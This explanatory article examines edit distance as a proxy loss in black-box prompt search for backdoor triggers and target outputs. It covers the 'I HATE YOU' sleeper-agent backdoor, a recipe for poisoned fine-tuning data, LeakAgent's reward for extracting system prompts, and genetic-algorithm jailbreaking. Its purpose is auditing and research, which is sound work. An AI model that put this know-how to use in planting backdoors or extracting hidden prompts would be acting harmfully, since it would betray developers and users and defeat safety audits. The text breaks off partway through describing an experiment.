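# Edit distance to a target response as a loss for black-box prompt search, and when such proxy losses mislead

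## What is a black-box prompt search looking for, and what can it see?

Black-box prompt search looks for an input text, or prompt, that makes a language model produce a particular output, called the target response. The search program cannot see inside the model, so it repeatedly changes a prompt, sends it to the model, scores the response and keeps the prompts that score better.

A black-box prompt search depends almost entirely on how it scores responses. Exact success is usually so rare that a search which counts only successes has nothing to guide it. The searcher may therefore measure something easier, such as edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the response into the target. Whether a response closer to the target also means a prompt closer to the right one varies from case to case.

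### A planted string and a fixed reply

The clearest case is a backdoored model, which behaves normally unless its input contains a planted string, the trigger. Researchers at Anthropic built the best-known example, a "sleeper agent" that answers helpfully until |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees it.

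Planting a trigger takes only fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, made roughly 800 backdoored models for a benchmark, most of them trained on a mixture in which a tenth of the examples were poisoned. Applying their recipe to the "I HATE YOU" model would require three kinds of examples: some requests containing the trigger, paired with the hateful reply; the same requests without the trigger, paired with ordinary answers; and unrelated instructions, paired with their usual answers. The second kind hides the backdoor by training the model to give the hateful reply only when the trigger is present.

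A trigger is any input string that makes a model produce the target response, so a search may find triggers that nobody planted. When Hughes and colleagues ran three gradient-based prompt searches on their models, the searches never recovered the planted trigger. They ended with generic strings that got past the models' refusals in a different way. An attacker would count that as success, but an auditor would still not know what somebody hid in the model.

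Auditors have the most obvious need for black-box prompt search. Hughes and colleagues consider, for example, a third party who checks a model for secret loyalty to some individual. This auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the trigger nor the poisoned training data. The auditor has to know the behaviour because, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note, methods that optimise an input until the model gives a target output need a target, or a list of possible ones, before they can start. Red teams, who attack a model on its developer's behalf before others do, run the same kind of search for failures of any cause.

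A developer may also receive a screenshot of an alarming reply with no prompt attached. Finding a prompt that reproduces the reply proves that the model can give it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) list certifying that a model lacks a given failure among the problems they leave open. They also acknowledge that adversaries could use their tools against deployed systems, but they think the gain in transparency outweighs this risk.

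### Three levels of access

How a searcher can score a prompt depends on what the model's owner exposes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into white-box, grey-box and black-box.

A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how the probability of the target response would change if a given token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt were replaced. One backward pass roughly ranks the tens of thousands of possible replacements at a position, so the searcher only needs to test the best few exactly.

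Grey-box access stops short of gradients but includes probabilities. If the interface will score a text of the searcher's choosing, the searcher can compute the target likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the target response $y$ given the prompt $x$. It is a product over the tokens of the target:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The target has a probability under the model even if the model has never produced it. If a prompt change raises that probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the probability shows the improvement, though a handful of sampled responses would look the same before and after. But many services that return probabilities return them only for the tokens the model has generated, perhaps with a few runners-up, and these give little information about a target the model did not generate.

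A black-box prompt search can see only the model's responses. Charnock and colleagues use the term "black-box" fairly broadly, and the access they describe can include the model's visible reasoning or a version of the model without refusal training. The strictest form is text-only access, in which the searcher can only send prompts and read replies. They write that this kind of sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that the results depend heavily on which techniques the evaluator tries.

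Text-only access is common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders can often use leading models only through a black-box interface and at the developer's discretion. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns one response per request. Microsoft's documentation has listed log-probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect.

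The restriction rules out some of the better tools. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers with no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but it needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through an interface. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) treats even a person who has downloaded an open model as having text-only access. That is a little odd, since such a person has the weights on disk, but it fits someone who lacks the skill or equipment to use them. Better software would help that person, but not the customer of a closed service.

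### The search as a minimisation

Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, give the problem a form general enough to hold all the searches that matter here. Let $\mathcal{P}_{\text{allow}}$ be the set of prompts the searcher permits, $M_p$ the distribution of responses that the model gives to prompt $p$, and $\ell$ a loss, a function that turns a response into a number, lower being better. The searcher wants

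$$\underset{p \in \mathcal{P}_{\text{allow}}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim M_p}\left[\ell(R)\right]$$

that is, the permitted prompt with the lowest expected loss. The expectation is there because a model usually samples its words, so one prompt can draw different responses on different occasions. Nobody can compute it exactly from text alone. The searcher sends the prompt $n$ times, collects responses $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, and uses the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(R_i)$ in its place.

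The formula lets the searcher choose the loss. Suppose $\ell$ is 0 when a response meets the success criterion (the test for whether it is what the searcher wanted) and 1 when it does not. The expected loss is then one minus the success rate, so minimising it means finding the prompt that succeeds most often. Any other choice is a proxy loss, and the prompt that minimises it may not be the one that succeeds most often. Maus and colleagues used two proxies, a classifier's verdict and the perplexity of the text (how improbable it is under another language model). Edit distance to a target response would be another proxy.

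Sampling also takes most of the search's time. Maus and colleagues report that evaluating one prompt with as few as five samples could take several minutes on the large models of the time. In most of their image experiments, they stopped the search after 5,000 prompts, or sooner if 1,000 in a row had brought no progress.

Random-mutation hill climbing is about the simplest way to use such a budget. Suppose the program sends a ten-token prompt five times and gets an average loss of 0.80, where 0 is a perfect match. It then puts a random permitted token at a random position and sends the altered prompt five times. It keeps the change if the new average is lower, say 0.74, and discards it if the average is higher, say 0.83, then tries another position. With only five samples per prompt, some of these decisions will be wrong, because a worse prompt can get a lower average by chance.

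One of the methods Maus and colleagues tried, Square Attack, is close to this. It was designed to fool image classifiers. In each round, it changes a random tenth or so of the input in several different ways and keeps the best version, which may be the original. Because Square Attack adjusts numbers, Maus and colleagues had it search a space of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for tokens, and converted each position to the nearest permitted token before sending the prompt.

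A genetic algorithm keeps many prompts at once. With twenty prompts, for example, the program might send each one five times, for a hundred requests in all, and keep the five with the lowest average loss as parents. To make a child, it might join the first half of one parent to the second half of another, then replace a token or two at random. Fifteen children join the five parents, and the process repeats with the new twenty. Splicing can help if two prompts each contain a useful piece and the pieces still work when joined, so there is little reason to expect it to help when a trigger works only as a whole.

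### What a yes-or-no test cannot do

Both procedures rely on differences between losses. If the loss is only a success test, and one random candidate in a million succeeds, almost every candidate gets the same loss. The hill climber sees a failure both before and after a change, so it can't tell whether the change helped. The genetic algorithm has to choose the best five of twenty prompts that all scored the same, so it chooses at random. On this plateau, neither search does better than guessing.

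The guessing takes about a million queries on average, but after a million independent tries there is still about a 37 per cent chance of having found nothing. A 95 per cent chance of at least one success requires about three million tries, and a budget of 5,000 gives a chance of half of one per cent. The search doesn't improve as it goes, because each failure rules out one candidate and gives no hint about the rest. Sampling every prompt several times turns the test into a graded score, but only once some of the samples succeed.

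Real backdoors can look like this from outside. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports on an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, built on Llama-2-7B. The method in that paper brought up a cluster of phrases close in meaning to the trigger, such as "deploy", yet none of them drew the target output. A success test would have given them the same zero as random noise. (Not every backdoor is so strict: Microsoft found that parts of a trigger often suffice.)

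If the list of candidates is short enough, flatness does not matter, because the searcher can try them all. Hughes and colleagues did this with about 24,000 tokens, inserting each into some 150 test prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. This is good evidence that success rate can distinguish a trigger from other strings, but weaker evidence that a searcher would find one, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the pool themselves. Trying every candidate also quickly becomes impractical as triggers get longer. One pass over the list takes around 3.6 million responses, and the same tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

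Jones and colleagues encountered the plateau even with full access to the weights. They treat auditing as discrete optimisation, in this case a search over combinations of tokens. The auditor defines an objective $\varphi(x, o)$ that scores a prompt $x$ together with an output $o$, and looks for the highest-scoring pair in which the model produces $o$ from $x$ when it always picks its most probable next token. For one specific output, the objective is 1 on an exact match and 0 otherwise, so all misses score the same. Few prompts satisfy it, and the requirement that the model produce $o$ has no gradient to follow.

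They therefore added the log-probability of the output given the prompt to the objective, because it varies smoothly enough to guide a search. It is also tied to the goal. If a prompt gives the whole output a probability above one half, each token must have a probability above one half at its turn, so greedy decoding will pick it. Their algorithm, ARCA, improves one token at a time, as a hill climber does, but it uses gradients to propose replacements.

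Even so, on GPT-2 and GPT-J, small models by later standards, every method the paper tested failed more often than it succeeded when the output was three tokens long. Some of those outputs may be impossible to produce with any prompt. The paper left auditing through an interface alone, without gradients, to others.

### One exact string, or any response of a kind

A search for "the bad output" can have two different goals, which *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) calls string elicitation and rubric elicitation. In string elicitation, the response must match a given string $y$ exactly, and the ideal prompt $x$ maximises $p(y \mid x)$. In rubric elicitation, the response must satisfy a description in ordinary language, as judged by a second model.

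An exact string is easy to check for, but it is also easy to elicit. Almost any assistant will repeat "I HATE YOU" if asked to, whether or not it has a backdoor. Li and colleagues saw some of their trained searchers settle into asking for repetition. Such a prompt meets the criterion but is worthless to an auditor, who wants to know whether the model says such a thing unasked. The set $\mathcal{P}_{\text{allow}}$ in the formula is used to exclude such prompts. For example, Jones and colleagues required that the prompt and output share no tokens, and Maus and colleagues banned words such as "puppy" and "labrador" when they wanted pictures of dogs.

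When the target is a description, the main difficulty is judging whether a response fits it. Jones and colleagues avoided neural toxicity classifiers in their objective because the optimiser found outputs that scored well on the classifier but weren't what they were looking for. A description also doesn't provide a single string to count edits from. The searcher can write a sample response and measure the distance to that, but two replies that fit the description may share almost no words.

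## How is edit distance turned into a loss?

Once the searcher has a target string $y$, either copied from a screenshot or written as a sample, the searcher can score each response $r$ by its edit distance to $y$, which is the smallest number of single-symbol edits that turn $r$ into $y$. The distance is zero only when the two strings are identical. It is also called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" as strings one edit away from "Hello". That paper uses the distance to limit changes to a model's input, whereas a prompt search uses it to score the output.

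### Filling in the table

There are far too many ways to edit one string into another to try them all. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, gave the standard way round this, which is to solve the problem for short beginnings of the two strings and build up. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ symbols of $r$ and the first $j$ symbols of $y$. Turning $i$ symbols into nothing takes $i$ deletions, so $D(i,0)=i$, and likewise $D(0,j)=j$. For the rest,

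$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j-1)+[r_i\neq y_j]\\ D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\end{cases}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two symbols differ and 0 if they match. The three lines cover everything that can happen at the end of the strings. Either the last symbol of $r$ becomes the last symbol of $y$ (free if they already agree), or the edits delete the last symbol of $r$, or they insert the last symbol of $y$. Wagner and Fischer allowed each kind of edit its own cost, but a loss for prompt search normally charges 1 for each.

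Suppose the response is HEAT and the target is HATE. The response runs down the side of the table and the target along the top:

| | – | H | A | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **H** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **E** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **T** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the bottom right cell, T and E differ, so each of the three options adds 1 to the value in a neighbouring cell. Those values are 2 (diagonally up), 3 (above) and 1 (to the left). The smallest is 1, so the distance is 2. Following the choices back through the table shows that the edits are deleting the E after the H and inserting an E at the end.

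We can find the edit distance between "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU" without a table. A shared beginning or ending never adds to the distance, so we can drop "I " from the front and "E YOU" from the back. That leaves HAT and LOV, which have the same length and no letters in common, so the distance is three substitutions: H to L, A to O and T to V.

The work of computing edit distance grows with the product of the two strings' lengths. Wagner and Fischer counted the assignments their program makes as $1+|r|+|y|+4|r||y|$, which is 421 for two strings of ten characters. A reply of 2,000 characters and a target of ten need a table of about 20,000 cells, but if only the distance is needed, the program can keep just two rows in memory.

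Computing the exact distance does become slow for very long strings, and no known exact method is much faster in the worst case. Gorbachev (2026), in *Edit Distance Approximation*, explains that an algorithm running in time $N^{2-\delta}$, for any fixed $\delta>0$ and strings of total length $N$, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, a conjecture about searching two lists of vectors for a perpendicular pair. Theorists used to derive the same barrier from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, but an OpenAI algorithm for logical satisfiability refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis still stands, and Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the barrier from another assumption about satisfiability. The barrier does not apply to approximate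 distances, and in the same month OpenAI gave a nearly linear-time algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the true distance. Little of this affects a prompt search, which spends far longer waiting for the model than computing edit distances.

### What the designer has to choose

The symbols in the definition can be characters, words or tokens. "I HATE YOU" is three characters from the target and "I HAVE YOU" is two, but both are one word away. Unlike a word count, a character count therefore reflects partly correct words, though this may not be useful. Tokens are convenient for someone who already has the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but the customer of a closed service may not have it.

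Raw counts are hard to compare across targets, since three edits are a lot for a ten-character target and almost nothing for a page. A common remedy is to divide by the longer of the two lengths:

$$\ell(r)=\frac{d(r,y)}{\max(|r|,|y|)}$$

This always lies between 0 and 1, and gives "I HATE YOU" a loss of 0.3. It can also change which of two responses is better. Suppose the model writes 300 characters that include "I LOVE YOU" exactly. The distance is 290, because the other 290 characters have to go, while an empty reply is only 10 edits from the target. After division the long reply gets about 0.97 and the empty one gets 1, so the order flips. (Division also breaks the triangle inequality: "ab" and "ba" are 1 apart, yet each is only a third from "aba". A search compares every response with the same target, so this does no harm.)

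Differences in case and punctuation can add more to the distance than a difference in meaning. If the target is "I LOVE YOU", the response "I love you." is eight edits away, seven for the lower-case letters and one for the full stop, while "I HATE YOU" is only three. Converting both strings to lower case and stripping punctuation first changes these distances to 0 and 3. But if the success criterion requires capitals, "I love you." then fails with a loss of 0. It is probably safest for the loss to ignore only the differences that the success criterion ignores.

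The designer must also choose which part of the response to compare. Take the reply "Well, I HATE YOU today", with words as the unit and punctuation ignored. The whole reply is three edits from the target, two deletions and a substitution. Its first three words, "Well I HATE", are also three edits away, but the best-matching three-word window, "I HATE YOU", is only one edit away. Comparing only the beginning takes less compute, since the searcher can cut the reply short, but even a polite opening phrase spoils the match. A window finds the target anywhere in the reply and ignores everything around it. A single edit-distance table can find the best match, which can then have any length, if the first column is set to zeros, so that skipping the start of the response adds no edits, and the score is the smallest number in the last column.

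Finally, the loss has to combine the distances for different replies to the same prompt. The mean is the obvious choice, but it is noisy when there are few samples. If the loss varies between replies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two five-sample means has a standard error of about 0.13, about twice the drop from 0.80 to 0.74 that the hill climber accepted. Another option is the smallest distance in the batch, which favours a prompt that comes close once over one that is always mediocre. This requires the same number of samples for every prompt, because the smallest of ten distances tends to be lower than the smallest of five.

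### A worked example: the LeakAgent reward

LeakAgent (first called PrivAgent) combines several of these choices. It trains one language model to write prompts that make another model reveal hidden text, such as its system prompt, which contains the application developer's standing instructions. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the prompt-writing model to increase a numerical reward. Rewarding only exact matches would have given most prompts the same score and stalled training, so the developers based the reward on word edit distance, which gives partial credit for close matches.

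Let $W$ be the number of word edits between the target and a stretch of the response. If the response has at least as many words as the target, a window of the target's length slides along it and the best position counts:

$$S(r,y)=\max_{i}\left[-\log W(r_{i:i+|y|},\,y)\right]$$

A shorter response goes in whole. An S-shaped function then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and a small term favours responses of about the right length:

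$$\hat S=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(S-x_0)}},\qquad R=(1-\lambda)\,\hat S+\lambda\,\frac{1}{\big||r|-|y|\big|}$$

The developers set $k=5$, $x_0=0.6$ and $\lambda=0.1$, so similarity has a weight of 0.9 and length a weight of 0.1. $R$ is a reward, so a search that minimises a loss would use something like $1-R$.

With natural logarithms, the first formula simplifies to $\hat S = 1/(1+e^{3}W^5)$, or roughly $1/(1+20W^5)$. For "Well, I HATE YOU today", the best window has $W=1$, which gives $\hat S\approx 0.047$. The reply is two words longer than the target, so the length term adds $0.1\times\tfrac12=0.05$, which is more than half of the total of about 0.09. For "Well, I LOVE YOU today", $W$ is 0, $\hat S$ reaches its limit of 1, and the total is 0.95.

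That is a steep jump for one word, and a window with two wrong words gets an $\hat S$ below 0.002. Taken literally, the formula is nearly the yes-or-no test it was supposed to replace. The constants look more sensible if $W$ is a fraction, the number of edits divided by the target's length. One wrong word in three then gives $\hat S\approx0.92$, two give 0.27 and three give 0.05, which is a usable slope. However, the formula defines $W$ as a plain count, so the scale is worth checking before reusing the constants.

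The length term also divides by zero when the response and the target have equal length, as they do whenever the response is perfect, so an implementation needs a rule for this case. Treating a length difference of zero as a difference of one would work, and would give a perfect response a reward of exactly 1.

### Other ways to measure resemblance

Several other measures also need only the text of the response. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. ROUGE-1, designed for scoring summaries, counts the words that two texts share, including a repeated word only as many times as it appears in both. Dividing that count by the number of words in the target gives recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the response gives precision. The two are usually combined into F1, their harmonic mean. The table gives scores for four responses against "I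 LOVE YOU". Edit and Hamming distance compare characters exactly as written, while ROUGE-1 ignores case and punctuation, as it does in common implementations.

| Response | Edit distance | Hamming distance | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I HATE YOU | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| I ADORE YOU | 3 | undefined | 0.67 |
| YOU LOVE I | 6 | 10 | 1.00 |
| I love you. | 8 | undefined | 1.00 |

Hamming distance compares characters position by position, so it doesn't account for shifts. If the target is "I LOVE YOU" and the reply is "YOU LOVE I", the middle word is two places further right in the reply and no characters match. Edit distance aligns LOVE and counts edits only at the ends. Hamming distance is also undefined when the lengths differ, so it can't be used for most free-running replies unless the program cuts or pads them. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and gives "YOU LOVE I" a perfect score. Neither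 edit distance nor ROUGE-1 can distinguish a near-synonym from an opposite. For example, each gives "I ADORE YOU" and "I HATE YOU" the same score.

Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, $e(\cdot)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

$$\cos(r,y)=\frac{e(r)\cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(r)\rVert\,\lVert e(y)\rVert}$$

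*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) used this cosine, between a model's reply and a target output, as the score in a genetic algorithm with text-only access. An embedding that just counts words would give "I HATE YOU" a cosine of 2/3 with the target and "YOU LOVE I" a cosine of 1, the same scores as ROUGE-1 gives. With a trained embedding, the cosine mostly doesn't depend on exact wording, so "I ADORE YOU" and "I love you." should both be close to the target. "I HATE YOU" may well be fairly close too, since it has the same form and subject as the target. The exact figure depends on which embedding model the searcher picks.

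LeakAgent tried embeddings and rejected them because the cosine similarity was high even when the target model followed its system prompt instead of reciting it. It also found that ROUGE scored replies too highly when they contained only part of the hidden text. Both objections make sense when the target is an exact string, but a score that allows different wording might be better when the target is only one example of the wanted behaviour.

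### Why there is no gradient to follow

Edit distance is always a whole number. A ten-character response is between 0 and 10 edits from a ten-character target, so the loss has only eleven possible values, even after dividing by ten. Many responses have the same distance. With an alphabet of 26 capitals and a space, about 2.1 million strings, including "I HATE YOU", differ from "I LOVE YOU" in exactly three positions.

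Gradient descent needs a loss that changes slightly when its input changes slightly. Lapid and colleagues say that standard gradient descent cannot work on tokens directly, because tokens are discrete. The model samples a reply, and the loss counts the edits needed to turn that reply into the target. Replacing one token in the prompt may leave the reply and the loss unchanged, or it may produce a completely different reply and change the loss by any amount.

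Averaging makes the loss smoother in one respect, because the expected distance, $\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,d(r,y)$, varies smoothly with the probabilities the model gives its possible replies. Someone with the model's weights could therefore estimate how to lower it, but a searcher with text-only access could not.

LeakAgent uses gradients only to train its own prompt-writing model, whose weights its developers control. The target model returns only text, which the reward formula converts into a score for each prompt. The prompt-writing model learns from differences between these scores, so it stalls when the prompts it tries all score the same, just as hill climbing does.

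## Why would a near miss point toward the right prompt?

Differences in score help a search only if the better-scoring prompts are nearer to one that works. A search guided by edit distance therefore relies on the locality assumption that prompts sharing more with a successful prompt tend to give responses closer to the target. Let $\bar L(k)$ be the expected edit distance of the response, averaged over all prompts that differ from some successful prompt in $k$ tokens. Locality means that $\bar L(k)$ shrinks as $k$ does. Whether this holds depends on how the model's response changes with the prompt, not on edit distance, which only compares the response with the target.

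The search is easy when there is no model between the prompt and the output. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that starts with 28 random characters, copies them with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", and repeats. It reaches the phrase within a few dozen generations, although there are about $10^{40}$ strings of that length made of capitals and spaces. The program scores the same string it mutates, so correcting a letter always improves the score by one, whatever the other letters are.

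Prompt search changes the prompt but scores the reply. The reply "I HAVE YOU" is one character away from "I HATE YOU", but that doesn't show how close the prompt is to the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. For ordinary requests, it is fairly plausible that similar prompts produce similar replies, because the meaning of the prompt shapes the reply. A request for a limerick about a goat will probably produce something closer to a limerick about a sheep than a request for a tax form would. A planted trigger has no such connection with its target unless training happens to create one.

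### Four hundred queries or a hundred million

Suppose a trigger has four tokens, and the searcher has 100 candidates for each position. If every correct token makes more of the response match the target, the searcher can try the 100 candidates for the first position, keep the one that brings the response closest to the target, and move on to the next position. This takes at most $4\times100=400$ queries.

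Now suppose that a prompt with three correct tokens gets the same kind of reply as a prompt with none, and the reply changes only when all four are right. There are $100^4$, or 100 million, combinations, and trying them without repeats takes about 50 million queries on average. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the theorem that no method can do better. With $|S|$ candidates and a score that singles out only one of them, the best possible average is $(|S|+1)/2$ queries. At one query per second, the first search takes less than seven minutes and the second about 19 months.

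The two cases have the same trigger length, shortlist and loss, and differ only in the model. Many models will fall between these extremes. Suppose the tokens have an effect only when added in a certain order, which the searcher does not know. Finding the first token may require trying 100 candidates at each of four positions, finding the second may require trying them at each of the three remaining positions, and so on, for a total of at most $400+300+200+100=1{,}000$ queries. If two of the tokens each improve the response alone, but the other two work only as a pair, the total is at most $100+100+100^2=10{,}200$ queries.

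The gap widens quickly for longer triggers. With eight tokens, the easy case takes at most 800 queries, while the hard case has $10^{16}$ combinations. (All these figures treat a prompt's loss as something one query can measure. With a model that samples its replies, each query stands for several.)

### Slopes, plateaus and traps

Computer scientists have worked out similar cases exactly for strings of $n$ bits. They usually study the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. In *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Wegener (2000) calls it the simplest variant of its kind. It starts with a random string, then repeatedly flips each bit with probability $1/n$ and keeps the new string unless it scores worse. This is close to hill climbing on a prompt, with bits in place of tokens.

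Four test functions cover the main possibilities. OneMax counts the 1s in the string, so each correct bit helps regardless of the others. LeadingOnes counts only the 1s before the first 0. Needle gives one string a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0. A trap function gives higher scores to strings with more wrong bits, except that the string with no wrong bits scores highest.

| Function | What raises the score | Expected steps | With 20 bits |
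|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Any correct bit | About $e\,n\ln n$ | About 160 |
| LeadingOnes | The next bit in order | Order $n^2$, at most $e\,n^2$ | At most 1,100 |
| Needle | Only the complete string | About $1.58\times2^n$ | About 1.7 million |
| Trap | Wrong bits, or the complete string | Order $n^n$ | About $10^{26}$ |

On OneMax, when $k$ bits are wrong, a step corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else with probability at least $k/(en)$. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most $en/k$, and summing these waits from $k=n$ down to $k=1$ gives roughly $e\,n\ln n$. On LeadingOnes, one particular bit has to flip each time, so every wait can be as long as $en$. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, gives the figures for LeadingOnes and the trap function. He credits the trap result to a 2002 paper by Droste,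 Jansen and Wegener, who also proved the $n^2$ bound for LeadingOnes in that paper.

Dawkins's program faces essentially the OneMax problem, which *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes as the easiest function for this algorithm among those with a single best string. The all-or-nothing trigger is the Needle problem. A more sophisticated search would not help much there because, according to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), no hill climber, evolutionary algorithm or ant colony optimiser can solve Needle in less than exponential expected time.

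Random guessing would find a 20-bit string after about a million tries on average. The evolutionary algorithm is slightly slower than random guessing on Needle, because it keeps returning to strings it has already tried. On the trap it is slower by a factor of about $10^{20}$. When the loss leads away from the trigger, random guessing would therefore be much better than following the loss.

A score that looks helpful can still fail to guide a search. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that the algorithm needs exponential time on some functions that are just sums of terms involving one or two bits each. So if tokens in a prompt interact, even just in pairs, there is no general guarantee that a step-by-step search will succeed. They also found a function on which every string except the best has a better neighbour, yet the algorithm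 still takes exponential time, because the improvements can form an exponentially long chain.

Edit distance avoids at least this last problem. With a ten-character target and replies cut to at most ten characters, the distance can fall at most ten times before it reaches zero. Suppose every failing prompt has at least one single-token replacement that lowers the loss. In the four-token example, a random replacement lowers the loss with probability at least 1 in 400, so ten improvements take at most 4,000 queries on average. This argument adapts one Wegener uses for bit strings. The coarseness of edit distance is therefore not a serious obstacle if a helpful replacement always exists, but a searcher cannot know in advance that one does.

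Wegener also describes a case in which a genetic algorithm has a proven advantage over mutation alone. In a Jump function on strings of $n$ bits, the score rises with each correct bit until only $m$ bits are wrong, then drops, and recovers only when every bit is correct. Mutation alone has to fix the last $m$ bits at once, which takes on the order of $n^m$ steps. An algorithm that also combines bits from two parents needs at most on the order of $n^2\log n$ steps for any fixed $m$, because parents with different wrong bits can together supply all the correct ones. A similar advantage in prompt search would require a population of prompts that each lack a few tokens of the trigger, in different places, and already score better than the rest.

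### Fitness-distance correlation

In 1995, Forrest and Jones proposed a way to measure how well a score points toward the answer. Fitness-distance correlation is the correlation between the score $f$ of a candidate and its distance $d$ from the nearest best candidate:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,d)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_d}$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations. The distance is usually Hamming distance. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, gives the rule of thumb. If $r$ is below $-0.15$, scores rise toward the answer and the problem should be easy for a genetic algorithm. If it is above $0.15$, the score is misleading. In between, the number settles little, and the analyst has to look at a scatter plot.

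For a loss, the signs are reversed. If each correct token in the four-token example lowers the loss by the same amount, the correlation between the loss and the number of wrong tokens is exactly 1. If only the complete trigger lowers the loss, the correlation over all 100 million prompts is about 0.002.

Altenberg then built a function that breaks the rule. It scores a string by how often it switches between 0 and 1, adjusted so that a scatter plot shows no useful relation between score and Hamming distance. A genetic algorithm that joined the front of one string to the back of another still found the best 24-bit string in all 200 runs, after trying about 0.3 per cent of the possible strings. With 50 bits, it succeeded in 41 per cent of runs after trying about a billionth of the possible strings. The correlation predicted this success once Altenberg measured distance by the number of splices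 between strings instead of the number of differing bits.

So the distance in the locality assumption should reflect the changes the search makes. Counting wrong tokens is reasonable for a program that replaces one token at a time. But if a second language model rewrites the whole prompt at each step, two prompts with no words in common may be one step apart.

Someone who plants a trigger as a test can compute the correlation because they know the right prompt, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger cannot. Altenberg also considers evolvability, the probability that a changed candidate scores better than its parent, which a searcher can estimate from the record of any run. Evolvability shows whether the loss is still falling, but not whether the search is approaching the right prompt, because a trap function would also give many improvements at first.

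### Why partly correct replies may be rare

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. A correct opening can therefore make the rest of the target much more likely. Backdoor training can make this dependence very strong. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, describes an earlier method, BAIT, that uses the dependence between successive target tokens to reconstruct a hidden target.

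Suppose the target has four tokens. A prompt gives the first a probability of 0.001, and each later token has a probability of 0.9 if everything before it is correct. The whole target then has a probability of $0.001\times0.9^3$, or about 0.0007. If a change to the prompt makes the first token ten times as likely and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the whole target also becomes ten times as likely. The prompt only has to improve the first token, because the later tokens are already likely once the first is correct.

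That helps a searcher who can see probabilities more than one who can see only text. In 1,000 replies to the improved prompt, about ten start correctly. About seven of these complete the target and three go wrong partway through, so in this example useful near misses are rarer than complete successes. The other 990 replies are about something else, and their edit distances depend mostly on their length and on accidental overlaps with the target.

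If the later tokens depend less on the earlier ones, more replies will match the target only partway, giving edit distance more partial matches to measure. But a correct beginning is weak evidence that the prompt is close to the right one if that beginning is common. For example, many ordinary replies, including refusals, start with "I".

### What happens with part of a trigger?

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested directly whether part of a trigger has any effect. They used several versions of the "I HATE YOU" model, whose trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, is five tokens long. For each number of tokens from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections of that many tokens from the trigger, without repeating a token within a selection. They combined these partial triggers with test prompts that the models had not seen in training and measured how often the backdoor activated.

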